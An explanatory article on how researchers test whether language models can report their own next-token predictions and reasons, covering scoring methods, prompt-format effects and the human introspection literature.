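# Can language models report their own next-token reasoning? Self-prediction tests and how the prompt changes their results

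## What is a model asked to report about its next token?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token, or short unit of text, that could come next. A chatbot's software writes a reply by repeatedly picking one token, adding it to the text, and running the network again. Anyone with access to the network can read the probabilities directly. A user can also type a question such as "What word would you produce next here, and why?", and the model will output an answer in ordinary language. This answer is a *self-report*, and researchers have begun to check self-reports against the probabilities and the computation that produced them.

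People who hope to oversee AI systems partly by questioning them need to know when the answers match what the system computes. A true account of why a system produced an output could expose a bad reason before it does harm, while a plausible account unrelated to the computation would only reassure them. The next token is a good place to test for the difference because part of what the model computes can be read directly.

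### From text to a next token

Before the network runs, software cuts the text into *tokens*, which can be whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The tokens available to the model at a given moment are its *context*. In a chat, the context usually includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages and what the model has already written.

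A *forward pass* is one run of the network over the context. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and other components transform what has arrived at each position. The intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*. From the numbers at the last position the network computes a score $z_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

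$$p(w \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_w/T}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v/T}}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. $T$ is the *temperature*, which the operator chooses; $T = 1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The resulting probabilities form the *next-token distribution*.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, with the context "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the software has to choose a token from the list. It can always take the most likely one (greedy decoding), or it can *sample*, drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token more likely to be drawn. At $T = 0.5$, the probability of "all" would rise from 0.44 to about 0.58. Sampling also limits how accurate any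 forecast can be. At $T = 1$, the best guess about a single draw here is "all", which will be wrong 56% of the time even if the forecaster knows the distribution exactly.

A *base model* has been trained only to predict the next token in a huge body of text, most of it written by people. It may continue a question with another question, because such text often contains lists of questions. Developers make an *instruction-tuned model* by training a base model further on requests and good responses, so that an answer becomes the likely continuation of a question. The tuned model still works one token at a time, but the extra training shifts its probabilities, so its reports have to be checked against its own distribution rather than the base model's. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models, including both kinds,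 with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They used only openly released models because outsiders cannot get the scores from most commercial ones.

A *zero-shot* prompt contains no solved examples, such as "Which word comes next after 'The keys to the cabinet'?" A *few-shot* prompt first gives several solved cases, each a piece of text with its correct next word, then asks about a new text. The network's parameters are the same in both. The examples only add context, though they can change the answer a good deal.

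### Which token, how probable, and why

Suppose the *object-level prompt*, the ordinary text that the model continues, is "The keys to the cabinet". This example involves English subject-verb agreement, which *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) also uses to introduce two ways of examining a model. *Direct measurement* means reading the model's probabilities for the candidate words without asking it anything. A *metalinguistic prompt* is a question about the text, such as which of two words is the better continuation.

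Suppose a model's directly measured probabilities for the next word are 0.60 for "are", 0.20 for "were" and 0.05 for "is" (invented figures). Someone asks the same model which word it would produce next, how probable that word is, and why. The model's answer is "are", about 95 percent, because "keys" is plural.

The word is right because "are" has the highest probability, but the percentage is 35 points too high. Both checks need only the list of probabilities, although a fair score has to account for things like the order of a question's options. A model's report about its own output, like the first of these answers, is a *self-prediction*.

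The probabilities 0.60, 0.20 and 0.05 don't show why the model assigned them, so an experimenter has to change something and see what happens. The easiest thing to change is the input. The experimenter can replace "keys" with "key", run the model again, and check whether probability moves from "are" to "is". If it does, whether the noun was singular or plural affected the prediction.

If the same prompt comes at the end of a longer text that already contains the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the hook," the model may again output "are" and again give the plural noun as its reason. But copying could also be the cause, because some attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. An experimenter can test this by changing the earlier "are" to "were". If the most probable next token switches to "were", the earlier sentence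 was influencing the choice, and the plural noun cannot explain the switch, since both verbs agree with a plural. With access to the model's internals, the experimenter could also disable the heads that seem to do the copying and measure how far the probability of "are" falls.

Several causes can also combine to determine a token. Grammar might rule out "is" while copying picks "are" over "were", in which case "because 'keys' is plural" is true but omits the copying. A *faithful explanation* names what determined the output. A reason can be correct as English grammar, and even correctly predict what would happen in other texts, without being faithful.

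### Why a fluent reason is weak evidence

Much of models' training text consists of people giving reasons, as in grammar books, exam answers and forum posts that explain a choice of word. A model that has learned to continue such text can produce "because 'keys' is plural" from the question alone. It would very likely produce the same sentence if another writer had chosen the verb. Lindsey (2025) makes a similar point about introspection in general in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, noting that the training data include demonstrations of introspection, which give models a "playbook" for acting like introspective agents whether or not they are.

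A model can describe itself accurately without examining itself. In Lindsey's example, a model correctly describes itself as a transformer-based language model (transformers are the usual design for such networks), but only because its training included that fact. Lindsey therefore requires *grounding* as well as accuracy, meaning that the description would have been different if the internal state had been different. The reason about "keys" could be grammatically correct and still fail this test.

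Something similar may hold for the easier question of which word comes next. Song and colleagues argue that models do not introspect when they answer questions about language. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) suggests that, if that is right, the answers might come from factual knowledge, like knowing a bread recipe, that is distinct from the knowledge that sets the probabilities. The two would often agree simply because both reflect English.

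Ordinary training also offers little obvious reward for a true account of the model's own workings. Base training rewards predicting text by other authors, and later training mostly rewards responses that people like or that a program can verify. A true account is still possible. When a model writes a reason after its answer, the later forward passes can draw on activations from the earlier ones, so information about the computation may be within reach. Extra training may also help. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models can't always explain their internal features from the start, but that a small amount of fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) can teach them to. Readers can't tell from a reason's fluency whether the model used information about its computation or only produced a plausible explanation.

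### The human precedent

Psychologists encountered this problem in people long before anyone could test it in machines. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people usually explain their own judgments and choices by judging which causes would be plausible, using theories they share with those around them, rather than by remembering the mental process.

One of their experiments closely resembles the next-token case. They had 81 male psychology students memorise a list of word pairs and then answer word-association questions. Some students had learned the pair "ocean-moon", which the experimenters expected to make "Tide" a more likely answer when they later asked for the name of a detergent. All eight such cues made the target word more common, raising its average frequency from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs,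 but they almost never mentioned the pairs when asked why they had given their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. These reports did not match the actual influence. For some target words, nobody reported an effect, and for at least one, 2.4 times as many people reported an effect as the experimenters estimated the cue had influenced.

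In another study, 52 passersby judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked.

The comparison with outside observers is the stronger part of the design, because wrong answers alone would show only that people make mistakes. The observers had not taken part and were given only a description of the situation. In the word-association study, their guesses about which cues would work correlated positively with the students' reports about which cues had worked. Both the guesses and the reports correlated slightly negatively with the cues' true effects.

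Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that produced accurate and inaccurate reports side by side. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. The experimenters varied five facts, among them whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and then reported how each fact had influenced each rating. Observers never saw the file. They answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her. Because the experimenters had varied the facts, they could calculate the true effects and correlate the reports with them:

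| Rating | Readers' reports with observers' guesses | Readers' reports with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The intelligence row matters most for anyone testing a language model. The readers were almost perfectly accurate there, but the observers' guesses also correlated 0.98 with the true effects. Readers didn't need to look inward to answer correctly, because everybody knows that good grades suggest intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than the reports of observers who have a general description of the case. Researchers use a similar test for whether a model has privileged access to its own states, with a second model as the observer.

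The experiments have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The memorised pairs may have been necessary but not sufficient for some answers, so "my mother uses Tide" could also name a real cause, perhaps the bigger one. Critics later reanalysed the job-applicant data and took them as evidence that people have access to their mental processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics mistake the causes of a decision process for the process itself, which is the proper target of introspection. On that view, a shopper could correctly report comparing the weave of the stockings without knowing that position had biased the comparison.

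On a different task, however, people reported the influences on their choices more accurately than observers did. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting computational models to the choices. Reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes and at 0.57 in a study of films. Observers saw all of a person's choices and earned money for judging the weights accurately, but their average correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Observers who resembled the chooser in characteristics such as age and background did no better than others, which counts against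 the idea that the choosers were merely applying a theory about people like themselves.

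## How is a stated prediction scored against the real one?

Nisbett and Wilson could only estimate how much a word pair or a position in a row had influenced people. Testing a language model on its next word is easier, because the model computes the correct answer, a list of probabilities, every time it runs. The experimenter chooses an object-level prompt and reads those probabilities or, if the company behind the model doesn't release them, runs the prompt many times and counts the outputs. In a separate run that contains none of those outputs, the experimenter then asks the model a question about the same prompt. Most of the difficulties are in the last step, scoring how well the model's answer matches the probabilities or counts.

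The wording of the question can also invalidate the test. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) note in *Looking Inward* that a model could answer "What would your output be given this prompt?" by ignoring the question and continuing the prompt, so they ask about a property of the output instead. In one example, the model is asked what the second character of its response would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model has to answer at once, without written reasoning. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) impose the same rule in *Me, Myself, and π* so that the model can't write out its response before describing it.

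However, asking for a property of the completion, such as its second letter, makes the result harder to interpret. The model has to predict "Fuji" and also spell it, so a wrong letter may only mean that it spells badly. It could also get the letter right by luck, since many other completions have "u" as their second letter.

### Choosing between two words

Song and colleagues avoid the spelling problem by offering two candidate words, $w_1$ and $w_2$, to follow a text $C$. Their direct measurement is the difference between the two log probabilities:

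$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(w_1 \mid C) - \log P(w_2 \mid C)$$

A positive value means that the model favours $w_1$. For the self-report they use questions such as "Which word are you more likely to produce after" the text, with the words listed as options 1 and 2, and read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". They do this twice, once with $w_1$ as option 1 (prompt $p_1$) and once with $w_1$ as option 2 (prompt $p_2$), and take the average:

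$$\Delta\text{Meta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(\log P(\text{"1"} \mid p_1) - \log P(\text{"2"} \mid p_1)\big) + \big(\log P(\text{"2"} \mid p_2) - \log P(\text{"1"} \mid p_2)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose that after "She put the letter back in the", a model gives "envelope" a probability of 0.30 and "drawer" 0.10. Its direct preference for "envelope" is log 0.30 − log 0.10, which is 1.10 in natural logarithms. With "envelope" as option 1, the model gives the answers "1" and "2" probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, a preference for "envelope" of 0.20. With the options swapped, so that "2" stands for "envelope", it gives "1" and "2" probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, a preference for "envelope" of −0.41. The average over the two orders is about −0.10.

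The model favours whichever option comes first. Averaged over both orders, its report slightly favours "drawer", although the model is three times as likely to produce "envelope" as "drawer". An experimenter who used only the first order would have counted the report as correct.

The same numbers also give the size of the bias. Suppose the model adds a fixed bonus $b$ to the log odds of whichever option comes first, and its log odds for "envelope" without that bonus are $c$. Then $b + c = 0.20$ and $b - c = 0.41$, so $b$ is about 0.30 and $c$ is about −0.10. Averaging the two orders removes the bonus completely only if it is the same size in both.

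I would trust the sign of ΔMeta more than its size.

The best answer to "Which word is more likely?" is "envelope" whether its probability is 0.30 against 0.10 for the other word or 0.30 against 0.29, so a model trained to answer correctly has reason to put nearly all its probability on "envelope" in both cases. Wagner and Abend (2026) use a biased coin to make the general argument in *Express Your Doubts*. Someone who wants to predict a toss correctly should always name the more likely side, so the probabilities behind a model's answers need not match the probabilities of the outcomes. Song and colleagues treat the size of ΔMeta as the degree of preference, and a model could do poorly on that measure even if its ΔMeta always had the right sign.

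The choice of texts also affects how much can be inferred from agreement. Two of Song and colleagues' four sets of 1,000 items come from Wikipedia and news articles, and pair the original last word with a random word of similar frequency. One item is "Some cosmetics additionally use olive oil as their", followed by "base" or "untrained". Nearly any competent model will prefer "base" by both methods, so agreement there is weak evidence that the report draws on the model's own probabilities. The other two sets consist of nonsense sentences and random strings of words, for which neither ending is correct, so knowing English isn't enough to make the two methods agree.

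### The best possible score

Sampling the output limits how well any forecast can score, as in the "So long and thanks for" example, and sampling the self-report too lowers the score further. Suppose a model produces "envelope" with probability 0.6 and "drawer" with probability 0.4, and its self-reports follow the same distribution. An output and a report sampled independently will agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A forecaster who always says "envelope" will be right 60% of the time, which is the maximum. A score of 55%, which looks little better than a coin flip, would therefore be close to the maximum here.

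Binder and colleagues avoid this ceiling in their main tests by running the object-level prompt at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), so a perfect forecaster could score 100%. But this method treats near ties as certainties. If the top two words have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, predicting the second scores no better than predicting a word with zero probability.

Sampling may hardly affect the first token of a chatbot's reply. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 on a set of maths problems, while the base model's probabilities were more spread out. A forecaster could predict the tuned model's first token correctly almost every time, but if the model opens most of its replies the same way, so could anyone who had seen a few of them.

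### Better than guessing

Binder and colleagues compare each score with a baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer to that type of question. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always predicting "even" is right 80% of the time, without using the sequence. Before any special training, the models they tested did about as well as this baseline. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, averaged 32.6%.

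That low figure reflects refusals as well as self-knowledge. Untrained models refused about half of the questions about their own hypothetical behaviour, sometimes objecting that a language model can't predict what it would have said. Binder and colleagues count refusals and badly formatted predictions as wrong, so that a model can't gain by declining to answer. The Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark from 2024, is more lenient. Inspect Evals' *SAD*, a public implementation of part of it, gives each invalid answer a fraction of a point, $r$, equal to the accuracy of random guessing. With $C$ correct answers and $I$ invalid ones out of $N$ questions, the score is $(C + rI)/N$. A model that gets 30 of 100 four-option questions right, gets 20 wrong and refuses 50 would score 30% if refusals count as wrong, 42.5% if they are credited at the chance rate, and 60% if they are left out. Two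 studies that treat refusals differently could therefore report very different self-knowledge in the same model.

Chance agreement causes a similar problem when both methods are usually right. Suppose the probabilities and the self-reports each pick the grammatical sentence in 90% of pairs. Even if their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree 82% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

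Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is at chance level. In this invented case, an observed agreement of 86.5% gives a kappa of only 0.25. Song and colleagues found a kappa of about 0.25 between the two methods on grammar questions, even though most models were accurate under both.

They also calculate the Pearson correlation between ΔDirect and ΔMeta across many items, which takes the strength of each preference into account. The correlation is 1 when the points fall exactly on a rising straight line, but it ignores scale. If every ΔMeta were a tenth of the matching ΔDirect, the correlation would still be 1, so a high value does not mean the model can state its probabilities accurately.

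### Comparing whole distributions

If the self-report gives a probability for every candidate, the experimenter can compare it with the real distribution using the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) defines it for whole strings of text; for a single next word it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

where $P$ is the real distribution and $Q$ the stated one. It is zero when they are identical and grows as $Q$ gives too little probability to words that the model often produces. Suppose again that the real probabilities are 0.6 for "envelope" and 0.4 for "drawer":

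| Stated probabilities (envelope / drawer) | Names the likelier word? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 / 0.40 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.45 / 0.55 | No | 0.05 |
| 0.90 / 0.10 | Yes | 0.31 |
| 1.00 / 0.00 | Yes | Infinite |

The report that names the wrong word has a lower divergence than two reports that name the right one. Both scores are valid, but one measures whether the report names the most likely word, while divergence measures how closely its stated probabilities match the real ones. A claim that a model predicts itself well therefore needs to specify the measure used.

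KL divergence can also be infinite simply because the sample is small. If an experimenter estimates $Q$ from ten answers, an option that the model gives 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of never appearing. If $P$ includes that option, the divergence will then be infinite unless the experimenter adds a small amount to every count. Naphade and colleagues use KL divergence to compare a model's predicted and actual choices in ethical dilemmas, with ten runs for each.

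Binder and colleagues use a different measure, the *mean absolute deviation*. In their example, a model asked to name an animal outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If its self-predictions were perfectly calibrated, it would predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time, because "cat" and "bat" both have "a" in that position. They sample 20 times at temperature 1 for each of 1,000 prompts. They then group the properties into bins by how often they actually occurred, compare the average real and predicted probabilities in each bin, and average the absolute differences.

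Errors can cancel inside a bin. If two properties each occur 60% of the time and the model predicts 40% for one and 80% for the other, the predictions average 60% and the bin looks perfect. With only twenty samples per prompt, the estimate of a true probability of 0.6 also has a standard error of about 0.11. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but some properties will still land in the wrong bin.

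A model can also write down percentages. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes this method alongside two others: reading the next-token probabilities of the answer options, and telling the model to write out 30 samples in a row. The study uses written percentages because earlier work had found them the best of the three, but it aimed to match the opinions of groups of people rather than the model's own distribution. *Speak vs. Know* (2026), which also concerns group opinions, finds that written percentages capture the shape of a group's views but need not match the model's behaviour, while the option probabilities match its behaviour but are too concentrated on a few answers.

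Wagner and Abend recommend written probabilities for events in the world, because a model's next-token probabilities also reflect how people talk about those events. Their argument doesn't apply to self-prediction, where the model is supposed to report its next-token probabilities. If a model writes "envelope, 60 percent", that might be a good estimate of how often English writers use the word in that context, but the experimenter would still have to check it against the probability the model assigns to the word.

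### Words of several tokens

Models assign probabilities to tokens, though people ask them about words. To get the probability of a word made of several tokens, researchers usually multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. In many models this product is slightly wrong because the space between words belongs to the beginning of the next token, so the product leaves out the probability that the word ends there.

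*Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) compares "I was a matron in France" with "I was a mat in France". GPT-2, the model it uses, splits "matron" into "mat" and "ron". Multiplying the two tokens' probabilities therefore can't give "matron" a higher probability than "mat", even though "matron" makes more sense in the sentence.

Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive the same correction:

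$$P(\text{word} \mid C) = P(\text{its tokens} \mid C) \times \frac{P(\text{a new word starts next} \mid C, \text{word})}{P(\text{a new word starts next} \mid C)}$$

Suppose "mat" has a probability of 0.020 and "ron" follows it 90% of the time (invented figures again). Multiplying these gives "matron" a probability of 0.018, so "mat" seems slightly more likely. If all the remaining continuations start a new word, the corrected probability of "mat" is 0.002, while "matron" stays at about 0.018. The direct preference for "mat" falls from +0.11 to −2.20, and a self-report of "matron" is scored as right instead of wrong.

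The error is often harmless. When Pimentel and Meister repeated two earlier linguistic analyses with the correction, the measured quantities changed by statistically significant amounts, but the studies' conclusions held. The error matters most when one candidate is the beginning of another word. Such cases are probably rarer in Song and colleagues' test, because they took the original last words of their sentences from the 8,000 most common words in a standard list.

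### When the first token isn't the answer

Reading the probabilities of "1" and "2" assumes that the model is about to write one of them. An instruction-tuned model may instead begin with "Sure" or "The more likely word is". The two digits might then have probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001. Because ΔMeta depends only on their ratio, it would show a preference of 1.10 based on 0.04% of the distribution.

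In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the option letter with the highest first-token probability differed from the option chosen in the written reply. They gave six instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions, repeating each question ten times with its options in different orders. They trained a classifier to label the replies to opinion questions, and it was right 99% of the time. On 414 questions from opinion surveys, the two answers differed up to 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model. Refusals explained many of the mismatches, but far from all.

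The results on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, show how this affects accuracy:

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

*Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers generally scored better on MMLU than first-token answers. These models are old, and mismatch fell with size within the Llama 2 family, so the rates may be much lower in current models. Checking for mismatch is still worthwhile, because a first-token mismatch in a self-prediction test would look the same as a failure of self-knowledge.

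To make a digit or letter the natural next token, Song and colleagues add "My answer is" after the question and read the probabilities at that point. Inspect Evals offers a similar option that starts the model's reply with "Answer: (". Because the experimenter has written part of the reply, the probabilities describe what the model would answer after those words, which could differ from what it would answer without them. Comparing the probabilities with a sample of freely written replies would show how often the answers differ.

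### The Situational Awareness Dataset and later tests

Laine and colleagues' Situational Awareness Dataset was an early attempt to include this kind of self-prediction in a benchmark. It has 16 tasks and over 12,000 questions on what models know about themselves and their circumstances, such as whether they are talking to a user or being tested. Its Predict Tokens task is the closest to next-token self-prediction. The Inspect Evals version of the dataset omits both that task and the rule-prediction task. It covers five multiple-choice tasks on subjects such as facts about language models and the stages of their development, so a good score on it is no evidence that a model can predict its next token.

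Binder and colleagues ran GPT-4o on Predict Tokens, where it scored 0.26, and only 0.27 when the prompt reminded it of its situation. They then trained one copy to predict properties of its own outputs and another on similar tasks with solved examples, so that it could learn the format without predicting itself. The self-prediction copy scored 0.41 and the other stayed at 0.26, which suggests that practice with the format didn't cause the improvement. The gain was narrow, however, because Predict Tokens closely resembles the training, and on the whole dataset the self-prediction copy scored 0.48, against 0.47 for the original model.

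*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) moves further from single tokens by testing whether models can predict how difficult they will find a question, whether they will refuse it and what associations they will make. It describes the Situational Awareness Dataset as having no tasks that require a model to simulate itself, which seems to conflict with that dataset's Predict Tokens task.

In Introspect-Bench, a 2026 set of tests by Naphade and colleagues, a model has to name one of the first ten words of the response it would give to a prompt. They ask for words instead of tokens because a token that merely completes a word is too easy to guess. The ten models they tested scored between 38.2% and 60.4%. This looks like progress, because Binder and colleagues had found that even after training, GPT-4o couldn't predict the third word of its output better than by always guessing the most common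 answer. But the two studies used different prompts, and 60.4% is less impressive if a guess such as "the" would often have been right.

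## Why can a zero-shot question mislead?

Asking a model which word it would produce after "The keys to the cabinet" gives it a new prompt. The model processes the whole question, including the quoted text, and computes a distribution over what comes after it. If $C$ is the original prompt and $q(C)$ is a question that quotes it, the original prediction for the next word $w$ is $p(w \mid C)$, but the answer comes from $p(w \mid q(C))$. As Hu and Levy point out in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, a model that did the task perfectly would give the same probabilities in both cases. Real models may not.

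Suppose, as before, that the model gives "are" a probability of 0.60 and "were" 0.20 after the original text. After the question, it might give 0.50 to "The", as the start of "The next word would be", 0.15 to "are" and 0.02 to "were" (all invented figures). Most of the probability has moved to words that could start a reply. The question has also changed the relative probabilities of the two verbs, since "are" now has 88% of their combined probability, up from 75%.

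The network processes the quoted words as it reads the question, and it may compute something close to the original prediction when it reaches "cabinet". Attention heads could carry that information forward to the answer, but whether they do depends on what the model learned in training. A zero-shot prompt has no solved examples that might help.

### Continuing the question or answering it

A base model may continue a question with another question or more detail from the person asking, instead of an answer. The word "are" could then get little probability even if the model strongly predicts it in the original sentence. Ending the prompt with "Answer:" makes an answer more likely.

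Even so, a question can be a poor way to test a model. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) compared log probabilities with prompts as tests of whether models can tell plausible events from implausible ones. Log probabilities worked for both base and instruction-tuned models, but with most prompts, most models scored at or below chance. The base version of Mistral did beat chance with some prompts, so a model can sometimes answer a question without instruction tuning.

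Instruction tuning makes a model more likely to answer, but it also changes what the model predicts after ordinary text. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* reports that instruction tuning can make log probabilities less sensitive to plausibility. Chat models also use a *chat template*, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the developer's instructions, the user's message and the assistant's reply. Developers train the model to write the assistant's part. If a user sends only the words "The keys to the cabinet", the most likely first token may be "It", as in "It looks like your message was cut off", and "are" may be very unlikely.

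This makes "the word you would produce next" ambiguous. The right answer could be "It" if the text is a user's message, or "are" if the model is continuing a sentence in its own reply. An experimenter who asks about one case but measures the other will record an error that doesn't reflect the model's self-knowledge.

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* deals with this by putting the sentence to be measured in the assistant's part of the template. In one test item, the user asks "Who did Phil give a book to?" and the study measures the probability of "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" as the reply. Some items have no such question, so the user's message is empty. In others, the reply starts with "Therefore," to encourage a conclusion from the facts in the user's message. These choices are reasonable, but each of them can change the probabilities. Since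 the study used the chat format for every measurement, its results can't show how large the format's effect is.

### Three ways to ask

Hu and Levy compared direct measurement with three metalinguistic prompts, all zero-shot. In their simplest task, the model has to predict the last word of a sentence such as "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large wings". The direct method gives the model everything up to "large" and reads the probability of "wings". The prompts differ in where they put this text:

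- MetaQuestionSimple asks "What word is most likely to come next in the following sentence?" and then gives the text. The model's answer comes immediately after "large".
- MetaInstruct tells the model that it is a helpful writing assistant, instructs it to name the likeliest next word, and then gives the text. The answer again comes immediately after "large".
- MetaQuestionComplex introduces the text as the beginning of an English sentence, gives it, and then adds "What is the best next word? Answer:". Seven words now separate "large" from the answer.

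This task used 384 simple statements of fact and 222 items from March 2023 news articles, which were very unlikely to be in the models' training data. A second task used 395 pairs of possible last words, such as "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the". The other two tasks used 735 pairs of sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". In one, the model judged each sentence alone, answering "Yes" or "No". In the other, it was given both sentences and answered "1" or "2".

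Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models, with 80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. Direct measurement nearly always did best at finding the right word or sentence. One of the few exceptions was the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted final words best with MetaInstruct.

They also measured how closely the answers followed the model's own probabilities, using the Pearson correlation between the two methods across items. These are the averages over the six models:

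| Task | MetaQuestionSimple | MetaInstruct | MetaQuestionComplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Choose between two last words | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Judge one sentence | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Choose between two sentences | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Hu and Levy conclude that agreement gets worse as the task and the prompt become less like ordinary next-word prediction. The results in the top row have another possible explanation. Two of the prompts end with the unfinished sentence, so a model that ignored the question and just continued the sentence would agree with its direct predictions almost perfectly. The older OpenAI model text-curie-001, which had none of the extra training that its two successors received, fits this pattern, with last-word correlations of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.43. The two high figures may show only that it was continuing the text. Binder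 and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about a property of the output.

MetaQuestionComplex prevents this by putting the question after the text, and text-davinci-003, the most heavily trained of the OpenAI models, still reached 0.66. But the prompt also asks for the "best" word instead of the "most likely" one. This change in wording, rather than the distance between the text and the answer, could explain some of the lower agreement.

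In both sentence tasks, the model has to turn a judgment into "Yes", "No", "1" or "2" and can't answer by continuing the text. Correlations are about 0.2 with every prompt, so for these models the answer format seems to have mattered more than the wording of the question. Showing both sentences together improved accuracy, at least for the models that were above chance, but hardly raised agreement with the direct measurements.

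The experiment is limited by its use of only three wordings of each question and of models that are small or old by current standards. Flan-T5 also can't give the probability of a whole sentence in the usual way, so Hu and Levy approximated it by hiding each word in turn and adding up the log probabilities of the missing words. In a small Mandarin follow-up, where text-davinci-003 had to pick the better of two sentences, direct measurement was right about 60% of the time and the prompts about 80%. Hu and Levy suggest that a model trained mainly for English may need some Chinese context before its probabilities for a Chinese sentence are useful.

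### Task demands

Developmental psychologists face a similar problem with children. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, long before they can say it. A test that required speech would wrongly suggest that they didn't know the word. Speaking is a *task demand*, something the test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applies the idea to language models.

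The demands of a task are different from its difficulty. Larger numbers make a sum harder, but putting the same sum into a story about shopping adds a demand, because the solver must also extract the numbers. Asking a model about the next word also adds demands. The model has to interpret the question, use its prediction for the quoted text and express the result in the right form, whereas reading its probabilities requires only the prediction.

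Hu and Frank tested whether such demands harm weaker models more, using 13 base models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For word prediction, they used short passages whose last word depends on the whole passage. They compared the log probability of that word after the passage alone with its log probability after a question that quoted the passage and ended in "Prediction:". For grammar, they used pairs of sentences and compared the sentences' probabilities with the model's choice of "1" or "2".

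They call the advantage of the less demanding method the *demand gap*. For grammar, where $a_d$ is the accuracy of direct measurement and $a_q$ the accuracy of the answers to the question, it is a difference in log odds:

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{a_d}{1-a_d} - \log\frac{a_q}{1-a_q}$$

A small model that scores 80% directly and 55% when asked has a gap of 1.19. A larger model that scores 90% and 80% has a gap of 0.81. The scale can give surprising results near the top, where scores of 99% and 96% differ by only three points but have a gap of 1.42.

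The gap shrank as models grew, both for word prediction (p = 0.005) and for grammar (p = 0.046). The grammar result is weaker because in two of the families, Pythia and OLMo, the models scored close to chance when they had to answer the question, and their gaps stayed fairly flat across sizes. A further test examined one 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at ten stages of its training. Its direct word predictions became good early and then levelled off, while its answers to the question improved more steadily.

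Hu and Frank found the same pattern with a different task demand. They tested models on digit puzzles either by having them write out the answer or by comparing the probabilities they gave to a fixed set of answers. Having to write out the answer lowered accuracy more for smaller models than for larger ones. On a set of trick questions, the difference between model sizes was not statistically significant.

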